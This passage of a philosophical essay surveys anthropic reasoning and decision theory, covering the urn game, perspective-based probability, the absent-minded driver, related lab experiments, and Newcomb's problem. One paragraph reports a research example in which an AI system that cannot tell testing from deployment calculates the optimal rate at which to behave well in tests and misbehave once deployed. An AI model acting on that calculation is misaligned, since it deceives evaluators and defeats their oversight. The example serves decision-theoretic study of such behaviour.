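The urn game is like the hallway case, since Alice exists before the draw and her ball could have gone to Bob. A reader can accept Alice's probability of 0.9 even if they reject everything Gao says about clones.

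Yudkowsky's version with copies is harder to classify. If the experimenter makes twenty copies and then assigns them to rooms at random, a copy who wakes in a green room can update to 0.9. But if he creates each copy in a room whose colour is already settled, Gao's reasoning about the thousand rooms suggests that the copy can't, and the reversal would then disappear from the puzzle that started the discussion.

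In the comments on dadadarren's (2022) *The First-Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*, benjamincosman tested the line between cases where a probability exists and cases where it doesn't. He described five machines, each meant to be equivalent to the next, that lead step by step from creating people in their rooms to assigning finished people to rooms. Some of the machines work from a "character sheet", which holds all the data needed to make a person. Dadadarren put the first two machines on one side of the line and the last two on the other. For the middle one, he said, the answer depends on whether a person's identity extends back to her character sheet before she exists. So on his view, an unsettled question in metaphysics can determine whether a probability exists.

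### Can two people share all their information and disagree?

In Gao's example, you are in one of two rooms, and a clone occupies the other only if a coin lands tails. A friend enters one of the rooms and finds you. She assigns heads a probability of 1/3, while yours stays at 1/2. Gao argues that you are both right by counting meetings over a thousand of your own tosses. You meet her about 500 times, half of them after heads. She finds somebody in the room about 750 times, but only 250 of those meetings follow heads. The 250 meetings that she counts and you don't are with the other copy, and they all follow tails.

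The count is correct for the series that Gao describes, but it assumes his answer about which series is yours. If every copy keeps repeating the experiment and tallying the results, each tails adds a person who remembers tails, so after many rounds most of the people alive will remember tails in about two thirds of their rounds. Gao can consistently reply that the majority has nothing to do with you, but someone who thinks of herself as a typical copy will count differently and get 1/3 for heads.

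John Pittard also argued that people who have the same evidence and can communicate without restriction may rightly end up with different beliefs. Conitzer reports that Pittard knew his answer of 1/2 led to such a disagreement between two participants in an experiment, and defended it anyway. Gao thinks Pittard showed that every way of answering 1/2 has this result, but Conitzer says that the Halfer Rule avoids the disagreement in Pittard's example. SIA doesn't produce these disagreements, and Gao acknowledges that Katja Grace has argued for SIA on this basis.

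Conitzer adds that it would be trivial to make money from the disagreement. A broker could trade tickets that pay $1 if the coin landed heads. At each meeting, he could buy a ticket from the friend for 34 cents, because she thinks it is worth about 33, and sell it to you for 49 cents, because you think it is worth 50. He would make 15 cents however the coin landed.

Over the friend's 750 meetings, the broker makes $112.50 and the friend makes $5. By Gao's count, you also make $5, from your 500 meetings. The broker's profit comes from the other copy, who pays $122.50 for worthless tickets in the remaining 250 meetings. So you are not the victim if your money is yours alone, but if you share an account with the other copies, the account loses $117.50.

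Gao says that bets show what a person believes only if her money and debts are duplicated into separate accounts whenever she is duplicated, and a memory wipe also cancels whatever she won or lost in the time she has forgotten. He thus makes his probabilities safe to bet on by choosing accounting rules that suit them. But Conitzer's objection still shows that the disagreement leads to losses for people who reason exactly as you do.

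Gao's starting point doesn't entail his conclusion, either. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990) also begins with the immediacy of experience, but since every experience has this same quality of being "mine", he concludes that there is only one person in all conscious life. Part of his argument is statistical. On the ordinary view, you exist only because one particular sperm cell out of 200 million fertilized the egg, and the same had to happen for each of your ancestors, which he finds too great a coincidence to believe. Dadadarren says he developed his theory partly to oppose this view, and his reply to the doomsday argument applies here too, since Zuboff also treats being this particular person as the result of a lottery. But the immediacy of experience, which both accept, doesn't settle how many people there are.

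### Replacing "I" with a description

The opposite approach is to get rid of "I" and talk only about agents and what they observe. Ape in the coat takes a related position in *No, You Don't Need Self-Locating Evidence*, arguing that ordinary probability theory is enough and that the study of these problems went wrong by adopting confused frameworks. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* argues that statements containing words like "I" reduce to descriptions of how a system functions, and that anyone who wants such words to mean more than that has to address the problem of consciousness explicitly.

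Statements containing "I" can be translated without losing anything in the urn game, where the players have names. In Yudkowsky's version, "I am in a green room" becomes "someone with these memories is in a green room", which is true whatever the digit of pi is, so the probability stays at 0.5. A copy then asks what would happen if everyone with her observations gave the same answer, and adds up the results for all of them. Using the same probability for both decisions, and without needing the word "I", she correctly refuses the group's bet, which is worth −$20, and accepts the separate bets, which are worth +$6 to the copies together.

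But this works only if she cares about all the copies equally. Suppose the experimenter puts the original person in one of the twenty rooms at random and fills the others with copies, and that everyone who wakes cares only about her own winnings. Before the experiment, the original wants to take the separate bet if she finds herself in a green room, since this plan is worth

½ × 18/20 × 1 − ½ × 2/20 × 3 = +0.30 dollars

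to her. When she wakes in a green room with her probability still at 0.5, she values the bet at −$1 and refuses it. Removing "I" has brought back a reflective inconsistency.

She also can't translate "I am a copy", because the original and the copies all fit the description "someone with these memories". Painting a number on each person would help only those who could see their own number. Evidence also first reaches people in the first person. A scientist who writes "the needle pointed to 7" relies on someone having seen it.

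A finer description creates a different problem, which Gao discusses using a variant called Technicolor Beauty. The experimenters put up red paper on one of the two days, chosen at random, and blue paper on the other. Beauty wakes and sees blue. "Beauty is awake on the blue day" had probability 1 if the coin landed tails but only 1/2 if it landed heads, so the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Red paper would have had the same effect, so it seems she should have said 1/3 before opening her eyes.

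Gao thinks this reasoning must be wrong because it fails in another case. On an imaginary island, every family has two children, and on a certain holiday only boys may answer the door. You knock at a house that you know has at least one boy, so the chance that both children are boys is 1/3. A boy opens the door and tells you he is the older child. The chance stays at 1/3, because a boy was going to open the door whatever happened. It would have risen to 1/2 if you had asked to see the older child and a boy had come. The Technicolor reasoning implies that you should have said 1/2 even before the boy spoke, because he would tell you he was either the older or the younger child, and either answer would raise the chance to 1/2.

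Gao is right about the island, but the comparison favours his own view of Beauty. In a family with two boys, only one comes to the door, whereas Beauty wakes on both days if the coin lands tails, and one of those wakings is sure to be blue. The cases match only if just one of her wakings counts, which someone who answers 1/3 would deny. Still, the example shows a weakness in the proposal to eliminate "I". A rough description of what Beauty observes leaves the probability of heads at 1/2 and a detailed one moves it to 1/3, so the proposal's defenders have to say how much detail the description should include, and why.

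### Choices with no rational answer

Gao's theory is hardest to accept when someone has to act on a belief about who she is. In the discussion under a post by dadadarren (2020), *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments*, a commenter asked what to do in such cases. dadadarren called his own answer "simple yet unsatisfying". He said that if the person's only aim is her own interest, there is no rational choice to make. He applied this even to questions that are easy to settle. The answer could be written on the back of a piece of paper in front of her, and she would still have no probability for what is written there.

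Benjamincosman turned this into two games under *The First Person Perspective Is Not A Random Sample*. In the first, someone splits you into two people, L and R, and you get $1,000 for truthfully saying "I am L" or $999 for truthfully saying "I am not L". In the second, there are four of you, and the same payoffs apply to "I am LR" and "I am not LR". If you treat yourself as a random copy, you would say "I am L" in the first game, for an expected $500 rather than $499.50, and "I am not LR" in the second, for an expected $749.25 rather than $250.

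Dadadarren replied that no answer is better than any other in either game. He would say "I am L" and "I am LR", because always giving the positive answer saves effort. He accepts that the copies would collect more in total by following benjamincosman's calculation. But he sees that as a fact about the group, and asks why it should make the calculated answer best for him, since he is either LR or he isn't.

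Most people would find it hard to treat the game with four copies as a toss-up, and benjamincosman proposed a variant that makes the position look stranger. Each of two copies, L and R, has a machine that pays out for the correct button. Before they press anything, the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the machines. It lands tails, so the machines stay where they are. Dadadarren accepted that the toss changes the answer. In his view, there was no valid strategy before it, but "I am L" is the better button afterwards because chance has now decided which machine each copy faces. This follows from his distinction between random assignment and creation, but it means that a coin toss can make a choice rational even when the machines don't move.

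A copy who accepts his theory can also toss a coin of her own. In the game with four people, suppose she says "I am LR" on heads and "I am not LR" on tails. Whichever copy she is, she has an even chance of being right, so her answer is worth at least $499.50 to her. If she always says "I am LR", she may be certain to get nothing. A familiar rule for choosing without probabilities is to make the worst case as good as possible, which gives a selfish copy a reason to prefer the coin. So even if her probability of being LR is undefined, her choices need not be equally good. She would still earn less than the amount given by the usual calculation, and anyone confident in that calculation will think she is giving up money for no reason.

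A commenter on *Why am I Me?* proposed a case in which a powerful being called Omega appears to every human at the moment of death and asks whether she is among the last 95% of humans who will ever live. Those who answer correctly go to a wonderful afterlife. If everyone says yes, 95% get in, and if everyone says no, 5% do. Dadadarren repeated his objection that this measures the group's success, and said that he could forecast humanity's future only from the state of the world. He gave much the same reply to a commenter who had written with Caspar Oesterheld on the usefulness of self-locating beliefs, and who gave an example of an AI driver in which each policy is judged by the reward to all drivers.

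*Against Self-Location* (2024) offers some independent support. It argues that beliefs purely about who or when one is encode a person's practical goals, so practical rationality doesn't dictate what they should be. It also rejects the principle of dividing one's confidence equally among the possibilities, drawing on Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a "random" chord of a circle is longer than a given length depends on how one picks the chord. This position is milder than Gao's. On its view, a copy who says "I am not LR" because she wants as many copies as possible to be paid has made a reasonable choice, and the 3/4 in her calculation expresses what she wants. Gao would agree that her choice makes sense for the group, but he would still have no advice for a copy who wanted the money only for herself.

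## Does the same conflict arise for one forgetful person?

Much of the argument about the urn game concerns what one player may assume about the others. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, found a similar conflict in a problem with only one person. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along the highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he drives past both, he will have to spend the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and he knows that when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

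Suppose he can only plan to turn off at every exit or at none. Turning off gets him 0 and driving on gets him 1, so he plans to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because on this plan he passes both. Turning off now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for driving on, so he wants to change his plan. But if he had reasoned this way at the first exit, he would have left the highway there. He must therefore be at the first exit now, so he ought to drive on.

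A green-ball holder has seen a ball that might have been red, but the driver has seen only an exit, which he was certain to see. He therefore seems to have learned nothing, and his goal is still to get home.

### The plan and the revision

The driver can do better by leaving his choice to chance. Let *p* be the probability that he continues at each exit, with a separate random draw every time. In the bar, he values this plan at

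V(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3. Tossing a coin at each exit is worth 1.25. Tossing it once in the bar and obeying it at both exits is worth only 0.5, because he then never continues at the first exit and turns off at the second. In the bar, then, the driver strictly prefers the random plan to either fixed one.

Now he reaches an exit. Let *a* be his probability that it is the first. If he values the rest of the trip from the first exit, he gets 4*p* − 3*p*² again, and from the second he gets 4 − 3*p*. Suppose he chooses a new *p* for this exit and for any later one. Its value is

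W(*p*) = *a*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *a*)(4 − 3*p*).

The slope of W is 7*a* − 3 − 6*ap*, so the best new plan is *p* = (7*a* − 3)/(6*a*), or zero if that is negative. This equals 2/3 only if *a* is 1, which means he is sure he is at the first exit.

He has no reason to be sure of that. Over many trips with *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three. Three fifths of the exits he sees are first exits, so *a* = 3/5, which is also the answer SIA gives. The formula then recommends *p* = 1/3. Under his present beliefs, the new plan has an expected payoff of 1.80 and the old one 1.60. Yet if he used the new plan on every trip, he would average only 1, the same as if he never turned off.

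If he expects to have revised his plan at the first exit too, he should also revise *a*, which depends on how often he continues. He stops revising only when the plan he chooses is the one his beliefs assume. Putting *a* = 1/(1 + *p*) into the formula gives *p* = 4/9. This plan is worth about 1.19, so a driver who keeps revising until his plan is stable does worse than one who follows the plan he made in the bar.

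### Counting the second exit twice

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any paradox or inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one exit can determine what he does there, but not what he does at the other exit. He also knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other". They conclude that he should look for an act that is best at his current exit, assuming he follows the same policy at the other.

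Piccione and Rubinstein do this calculation themselves, as one of several ways to treat the problem. Suppose the driver continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he continues at this one, he expects

3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6,

and if he turns off he expects

3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6.

The two acts are equally good, so he has nothing to gain by departing from the plan.

More generally, if he continues with probability *q* at the other exit and adjusts his beliefs to match, continuing now is better than turning off by (4 − 6*q*)/(1 + *q*). The numerator is the slope of V, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches per trip. As in the reversed urn game, if he suspects he is departing from the plan, he has a reason to correct this, so the plan is stable even though he is indifferent at 2/3.

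The same numbers show why re-planning gives a different answer. Suppose *p* is made slightly larger. Per unit of change, continuing more often raises his expected payoff by 2 if he is at the first exit, which comes to +1.2 when weighted by 3/5. If he is at the second, it lowers his expected payoff by 3, which comes to −1.2 when weighted by 2/5. These two effects cancel. But the re-planning driver adds another −1.2, because if he is at the first exit now, the new *p* will also make him more likely to miss his turning later. He has counted the second exit twice, as the place where he may be and as the place he may be heading for. Beauty made a closely related mistake with her second waking.

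His calculation would be correct if he revised his plan only once. Suppose someone lets him reset *p* for the rest of the trip, but only very rarely, and equally rarely at either exit. When this happens, he is at the first exit three times in five, because he has followed the old plan until then. Resetting *p* to 1/3 then raises his average from 1.60 to 1.80, and in the bar he would have approved of the change. But if he resets *p* at every exit, he has already reset it at the first exit before he reaches the second, so his belief that he continues past the first exit two thirds of the time is false. The urn game changes in a similar way depending on whether one player or twenty can force the bet.

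Piccione and Rubinstein later turned this into a test. At each exit, a program calculates the driver's strategy, and he decides whether to carry it out or replace it with a fixed probability of continuing from then on. If he believes that he kept the program at earlier exits, the best plan fails the test for some replacements. Only *p* = 4/9 passes for every replacement, although they add that it would fail other tests.

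### A driver who cannot randomise

Even if the driver controls only what he does at the present exit, he has no stable plan if he has to choose a fixed act. Suppose he plans always to continue. At an exit, with *a* = 1/2 and the other act held fixed, turning off is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1, as in the first version of the story. Always turning off is also unstable, because a driver with that plan knows that he is at the first exit, and if he continues now he will turn off at the second and get home.

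In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to papers about their driver example, Piccione and Rubinstein defend the importance of the case without randomisation, which Aumann and colleagues had supposed everyone would find uninteresting. They argue that rationality means choosing well from the options one has, which may not include a random device. A real driver could keep a die in the car, but that would solve his problem by giving him a new option. Without a die, he has a best plan but will want to break it if he counts only the effects of his present act. Neither selfishness nor mistrust of other people can explain this reflective inconsistency.

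He could keep the plan by treating his choice as settling what he does at both exits. He would then compare the payoff of always continuing, which is 1, with the payoff of always turning off, which is 0, and drive on.

### The whole driver or the driver at one exit

Piccione and Rubinstein sort the responses by whether the driver plans before setting out and whether a driver at an exit can control what he does later. The table shows what he can revise under some of these responses, and what results.

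| Treatment | What a driver at an exit may revise | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| One revision of the best plan | His act here and at any later exit | 1/3 |
| Revision until belief and plan agree | His act here and at any later exit | 4/9 |
| Aumann and colleagues | His act here | 2/3 |
| Gilboa | One agent's act, with the other agent's given | 2/3 |
| Halpern | The rest of the trip, but only at the first exit | 2/3 |
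| Battigalli | His act here, and acts in situations the plan never reaches | 2/3 |

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, attributes the paradox to the model, which he argues should never include two decisions on the same path that the agent can't tell apart. His version replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to reach the first exit, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both follow the same rule, the only stable rule is to continue with probability 2/3. But the agents can also settle into different roles. If one always continues and the other always turns off, their average payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues is the one at the first exit. The driver can't achieve this because he doesn't know which role to play. Piccione and Rubinstein take this as a sign that Gilboa has changed the problem, and they doubt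 that a driver would think of himself as two people.

A more recent paper, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025), distinguishes the driver's story from its formal model. There is no contradiction in a driver forgetting whether he has passed an exit, and classical decision theory can accommodate this even if it rules out the usual way of drawing the decision tree. This preserves what is plausible in Gilboa's complaint, but it leaves open what the driver is choosing at an exit.

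Halpern lets the driver re-plan the whole trip but assumes that he does so only the first time he reaches an exit. That makes *a* equal to 1, and the original plan stands. One possible rationale is that anyone who wanted to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein object that the driver should then also draw conclusions from being content with his plan. If he confirms it now, he may well have confirmed it once before and be at the second exit.

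Battigalli's restriction comes from the difficulty of passing a message to one's later self. If the driver changes his mind, the person at the next exit won't know about it. Piccione and Rubinstein accept this for some teams, but point out that it can be possible to send an order without being able to send the information behind it. An officer watching a battlefield may be unable to describe it to the artillery but still able to tell them to fire. Similarly, a person might forget a long report but remember what it led him to decide.

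All these authors agree about the payoffs and about the value of each plan in the bar. They disagree about whether, at an exit, to evaluate the whole driver or only the driver at that exit. Evaluating the whole driver should mean comparing complete trips, which leads to 2/3. Evaluating the driver at one exit should mean using his belief about where he is and holding his act at the other exit fixed, which also supports 2/3 if he can randomise. The reversal to 1/3 combines the two methods, using the belief of the driver at one exit but varying the acts at both exits.

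This is close to dadadarren's diagnosis of the urn game. The plan made in the bar corresponds to the coordination strategy, and the choice at a single exit corresponds to the personal strategy. But as in the paperclip case, both strategies serve the same interest, here because one man gets the whole payoff.

Piccione and Rubinstein think that either unit could be reasonable. Aumann and colleagues object that the driver would need wizardry to control the next exit from this one. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious to assume, as Aumann and colleagues do, that a change of mind now says nothing about what the driver will do later in identical circumstances. This counts against the claim that only one analysis is legitimate. It doesn't support *p* = 1/3, however, because a driver who expects to think alike at both exits should also expect to have thought this way already.

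### What is the probability that this is the first exit?

The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.60 at an exit, even if he never changes his plan. Grove and Halpern noticed that he would accept 4/3 to call off the trip before leaving but refuse the same offer on the road.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) explain this with a passenger who has no control over the car. At each exit the car continues with probability 1/2. A ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both exits, which happens on a quarter of trips, so buying one at the start loses her $5 on average. At an exit, she thinks it is the first with probability 2/3, so her probability of passing both is 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and she expects a ticket to gain her $3.33. Buying at every exit earns her an average of $5 a trip, because she holds two tickets whenever she wins and often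 only one when she loses. She can consistently refuse a ticket at the start and plan to buy one at every exit, because these are different purchases.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule for the driver's beliefs that assigns each complete trip its ordinary probability, then divides it equally among the exits on that trip. This resembles SSA, and with *p* = 2/3 it makes *a* equal to 2/3 instead of 3/5. The reversal remains, because the re-planning formula now gives 5/12. The defence based on the present act also fails, because continuing is now worth 5/3 and turning off only 4/3. But if the driver assumes that his choice fixes his behaviour at both exits, and recalculates his beliefs for each possible *p*, this rule gives every plan the same value it had in the bar.

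So the belief has to fit the way he evaluates his acts, as Armstrong found with Beauty. If the driver uses the frequency rule and also treats his choice as deciding what he does at both exits, he counts trips that reach both exits twice and continues with a probability of about 0.53. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), EDT combined with the SSA-like rule can miss the best plan when someone faces two situations that look different but are very similar, because her choice in one is evidence about her choice in the other.

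On Gao's theory, the driver shouldn't have a value for *a* at all, since "is this the first exit?" has the same form as Beauty's question whether today is Monday. Without *a*, we can't make the argument for 1/3, but we also can't do the calculation showing that the plan survives. The driver would still have the plan he made at the bar, but he couldn't evaluate bets on where he is. That seems too little, since he can profit from such bets. If he follows *p* = 2/3 and at every exit pays 55 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if that exit is the first, he makes about 8 cents a trip on average, as the frequency rule predicts.

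### A good plan passes the test, but so can a bad one

The driver's indifference at *p* = 2/3 is an instance of a theorem that Jessica Taylor used in the discussion of the urn game and proved in 2016 in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. The theorem covers agents that repeatedly observe and act, choosing each act from the current observation alone. A policy is locally optimal if every act it sometimes prescribes is, by CDT, at least as good as any alternative for an agent that uses SIA to judge where it is and assumes that it follows the policy everywhere else. Taylor shows that any policy that is best ex ante is locally optimal.

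The proof starts with a policy that fails the test, meaning that after some observation it sometimes prescribes an act worse than another available one. Moving a small enough probability from the worse act to the better one raises the value of the whole policy by roughly the probability moved, times the better act's advantage, times the number of times the agent expects to make that observation. The original policy therefore wasn't the best. In the driver's case, this is the relation between the slope of V and his incentive at an exit.

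Cooper and colleagues start from this result of Piccione and Rubinstein's. In the original version, the driver is a team of selves, each of whom acts once and assumes the others will keep to the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein credit conversations with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a locally optimal policy may not be the best one available. If the payoffs are instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second, and 2 for driving past both, the driver should always continue. But suppose his policy is always to turn off. He then knows that he is at the first exit, where turning off gets him 1. If he continues, he expects to turn off at the second exit and get 0. Turning off now is therefore locally optimal, even though always continuing would have gotten him 2.

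A plan to continue with probability *p* is now worth 1 − *p* + 2*p*². At *p* = 1/4, a driver at an exit values both acts at 0.8, so this policy passes the test too, although its value of 0.875 is the lowest of any *p*. The best policy, a mediocre one and the worst one can therefore all be locally optimal in the same problem.

The urn game also has a good and a bad stable outcome, but a player there can expect the bad one because he doubts the other nineteen players, whereas this driver would have to doubt himself. Aumann and colleagues accept this and say that, because he is absent-minded, the driver can coordinate with himself only before he sets out. Their account therefore still needs the planning stage, since a driver at an exit cannot work out by reasoning which stable policy he should be following.

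EDT avoids this mistake. A driver who takes turning off as a sign that he turns off at every exit compares 1 for turning off with 2 for continuing, so he continues. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) states that every best plan is stable under EDT, and that every plan stable under EDT is also stable under CDT. If the agent faces only one kind of situation, as the driver does, the plans stable under EDT are exactly the best ones. With several kinds of situation, an EDT agent can also stay with a worse plan. For example, someone who has to make two matching choices, and forgets the first before making the second, may keep making the worse pair because changing either choice alone would spoil the match.

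### Finding the best plan

The driver can find his best plan with a little calculus, but finding the best plan for problems of this kind is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) identifies a class of one-player games in which rearranging the order of the player's acts makes the best plan easy to compute. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) shows that the policies stable under CDT, with probabilities assigned by the frequency rule, are exactly those that satisfy the usual first-order conditions for a maximum. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) shows that at least one such policy always exists if the agent may randomise.

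*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tests eight algorithms on 61 such problems. The one that guarantees the best plan finished on only 28% of them. The others search for locally optimal policies, and the most reliable of them reached one on 98%, including problems with millions of possible positions. In the reported cases where the best value was known, these faster methods also found it. But the paper also constructs a problem where they all return a policy arbitrarily worse than the best.

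Some of the problems involve an AI system that can't tell whether it is being tested or in real use, which puts it in the driver's position. In one example, the developer tests the system with probability 4/5 and otherwise deploys it. If the system passes, the developer repeats this step once, and deploys the system if it passes a second test. Misbehaving in a test ends the game with 0. After deployment, misbehaving is worth 10 to the system and behaving well is worth 1. If it always misbehaves, it gets an average of 2. Behaving well just once would lower this to 1.8, because the system would expect to misbehave in any later test. Always misbehaving is therefore locally optimal, but the best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth 2.43.

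### Drivers in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (2000; journal version 2002) argue in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab* that standard experimental methods can't make people absent-minded. They tested Gilboa's model instead, with pairs of people playing the two agents. When participants were repeatedly matched with new partners, their behaviour strongly supported the equilibrium that coincides with the driver's best plan. When partners stayed together, they learned to take different roles, with one continuing and the other turning off. The experiment supports Gilboa's prediction for two people who can't coordinate, but it doesn't show what one person would do. Huck and Müller also didn't ask anyone for a plan beforehand.

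In *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006; published 2009), Deck and Sarangi overloaded people's memories. Participants saw a long series of road maps, each one twice, and had five seconds to choose at each exit while also doing a matching task. Participants turned off more often than the best plan prescribes, which is the direction of the reversal. Deck and Sarangi also collected some plans, but participants could plan only one fixed act for both exits. With payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, for example, the best fixed plan is always to continue, whereas the best random plan is to continue two thirds of the time. A difference between plans and acts could therefore come from how the plans were collected.

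Levati, Uhl and Zultan corrected this in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies* (2013, in print 2014). They had 144 students in Jena fill an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and the computer drew from it at each exit. The students first made plans for 56 maps. They then saw each map twice, mixed with others, and filled a new urn each time without a time limit. For half of the students, the first urn applied to the first exit. For the rest, the computer decided at random which urn applied to which exit, so even students with perfect memory couldn't know which exit they were at.

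Participants continued less often on the road than they had planned. This held for all ten sets of payoffs that should produce a reversal, in all four versions of the experiment. Of these 40 differences, 37 were statistically significant at the 10% level and 35 at the 5% level. The average probability of continuing fell to 69% of its planned level when the exits came in their natural order, and to 85% when the computer assigned them at random.

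One set of payoffs multiplied the original driver's by ten. In the versions without questions about beliefs, participants in the natural order planned to continue 77% of the time but did so 53% of the time. With random assignment, they planned to continue 80% of the time and did so 76% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The re-planning formula, starting from the best plan, predicts continuing 33% of the time.

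The drop is larger in the natural order partly for reasons that don't indicate a conflict. Participants knew that later maps were more likely to be repeats, and they continued less often as the session went on. Actually remembering particular maps seems to have had little effect. Random assignment rules out both reasons, and a smaller drop remains.

It is less clear that the participants were re-planning in the way Piccione and Rubinstein describe. When Levati and colleagues asked them to guess which exit they were at, those who guessed the second turned off more often, even when the guess was no better than a coin toss. Another map paid 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 for driving past both. Turning off is the best choice on that map, both when planning and at an exit. Participants planned to continue only 2% of the time, but at an exit they continued 23% of the time. Levati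 and colleagues suggest that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. Everyone also made their plans before their choices, with no feedback in between, so the experiment can't show whether the order mattered or whether experience would have brought plans and choices closer together.

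## Does the first-person standpoint settle Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker?

The forgetful driver has to guess what he does at another exit, whereas in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, a predictor has already guessed what the agent will do. The predictor examines her and then sets out two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000. The opaque one holds $1,000,000 if he expects her to take it alone, and nothing if he expects her to take both. She knows these rules and that he is usually right.

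Suppose she could bind herself before the examination. Even if she follows CDT she would bind herself to taking one box, because her commitment would help cause the predictor to fill it. Once he has finished, nothing she does can alter the contents, and taking both boxes brings her $1,000 more whatever they are. CDT therefore tells her to take both. EDT treats her choice as news about the contents and favours one box before and after, provided the predictor's accuracy *R* is high enough that

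*R* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000,

which is true for any *R* above 50.05%.

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver who judges people well offers to take her to town if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. Say she values the rescue at $1,000,000 and he judges correctly nine times in ten. A plan to pay is worth 0.9 × 999,900 = $899,910 to her, and a plan not to pay is worth 0.1 × 1,000,000 = $100,000. Once she is in town, she already has the rescue, and paying only costs her $100. Paying would also give her no new evidence about whether she was rescued, since she can see where she is. CDT and EDT therefore both advise her to keep the money, although both would have advised her to commit to paying before the driver made his decision.

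The proof that the best plan survives new information assumes that the chance of each observation is fixed. This assumption fails in Parfit's hitchhiker, because what the rule prescribes for "in town" changes the hitchhiker's chance of getting to town. The proof fails for a different reason in the urn game, where what the rule prescribed for green changed a player's winnings when she drew red.

The timing of the commitment also matters. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends taking both boxes from any later standpoint. An agent who first hears of such an experiment at breakfast plans to take both boxes and does so that afternoon. She will probably leave with $1,000. That may count against CDT, but it isn't reflective inconsistency, because she never abandoned a plan she had preferred.

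### A choice that exists only from the inside

In *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT*, dadadarren defends CDT against the common complaint that its picture of the world leaves out the person who is deciding. He argues that it should leave her out. Someone who studies a Plinko board, on which a ball drops through rows of pegs into one of several slots, can predict with some accuracy where the ball will land, but nobody would say that the board decides where to put it. Dadadarren thinks the same is true of a computer or a brain when it is the object of study. In his view, only the person at the centre of a perspective decides, and he treats perspectives as basic.

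On this view, Newcomb's problem combines two separate problems. From the predictor's standpoint, the subject is something to analyze, like the board. She will take whichever boxes she is going to take, so a decision theory has no choice to advise her on. From her own standpoint she does have a choice, but then the problem must not include an analysis of her, and she has to treat the predictor's record as a statistic about other people. Dadadarren gives the example of a predictor who always guesses "one box" in a population where 90% take one box. He says that taking both boxes is then completely rational.

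Parfit's hitchhiker problem mixes two moments of one life. When the driver asks whether she will pay, the hitchhiker is reporting a forecast about a later self who will look back on this moment, not making a decision. In town she does decide, and CDT correctly recommends not paying. According to dadadarren, committing in advance works because it moves the decision from a moment that someone is predicting to one that nobody is predicting. CDT can evaluate a commitment like any other act, and it correctly recommends making one.

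The constant guesser example supports less than he needs. That predictor always guesses that a person will take one box, so it is right about every one-boxer and wrong about every two-boxer, and the opaque box is always full. EDT would also take both boxes, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The two theories disagree only if a person's choice is evidence about the box's contents. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

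Neal also shows that a predictor could manage this with ordinary statistics. In one of his stories, a town has been settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in what they eat, which books they have read and, to some extent, how they approach a problem like Newcomb's. The predictor, who might own the restaurants or have seen the library's records, is right 80% of the time both about people who take one box and about people who take two. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth $800,000 and taking two is worth $201,000. Nobody has analysed the subject's deliberation, and she has plenty of time to think and may change her mind. She is therefore predictable and has a decision to make, a combination that dadadarren says cannot occur within one problem.

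Neal thinks the chooser should take both boxes. Her choice may be causally linked in many ways to the data behind the prediction, but it doesn't affect what is in the box. He argues that whichever link exists, she would see that taking both was better if she knew about it, so she doesn't need to know which one it is. He gives the same advice as dadadarren, but without any theory of perspectives.

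Dadadarren can answer the charge of inconsistency with the argument that worked for the urn game. The hitchhiker can judge that it is better to be someone who will pay than someone who won't, and also that if she has already reached town, it is better to keep the $100. She would agree with both judgements in the desert and in town, so neither reverses.

But in the urn game no player could have prevented the loss alone, whereas the hitchhiker's trouble comes entirely from her own dispositions. If she follows CDT and has no way to commit herself, her honest forecast is that she won't pay, and the driver leaves without her. Calling her answer a forecast rather than a decision is accurate, but she is still stranded in the desert.

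### Designing an agent for many moments

A commenter on the post was surprised that an account so centred on the first person ended by recommending commitment, and asked what procedure an agent would use to reach it. Dadadarren replied that trouble arises when the self who is deciding is also the thing being analysed, and that commitment moves the decision to a different moment of the same observer. In Newcomb's problem, this is like asking what kind of machine or brain to design so that it performs well in such experiments, instead of asking what to do in front of the boxes.

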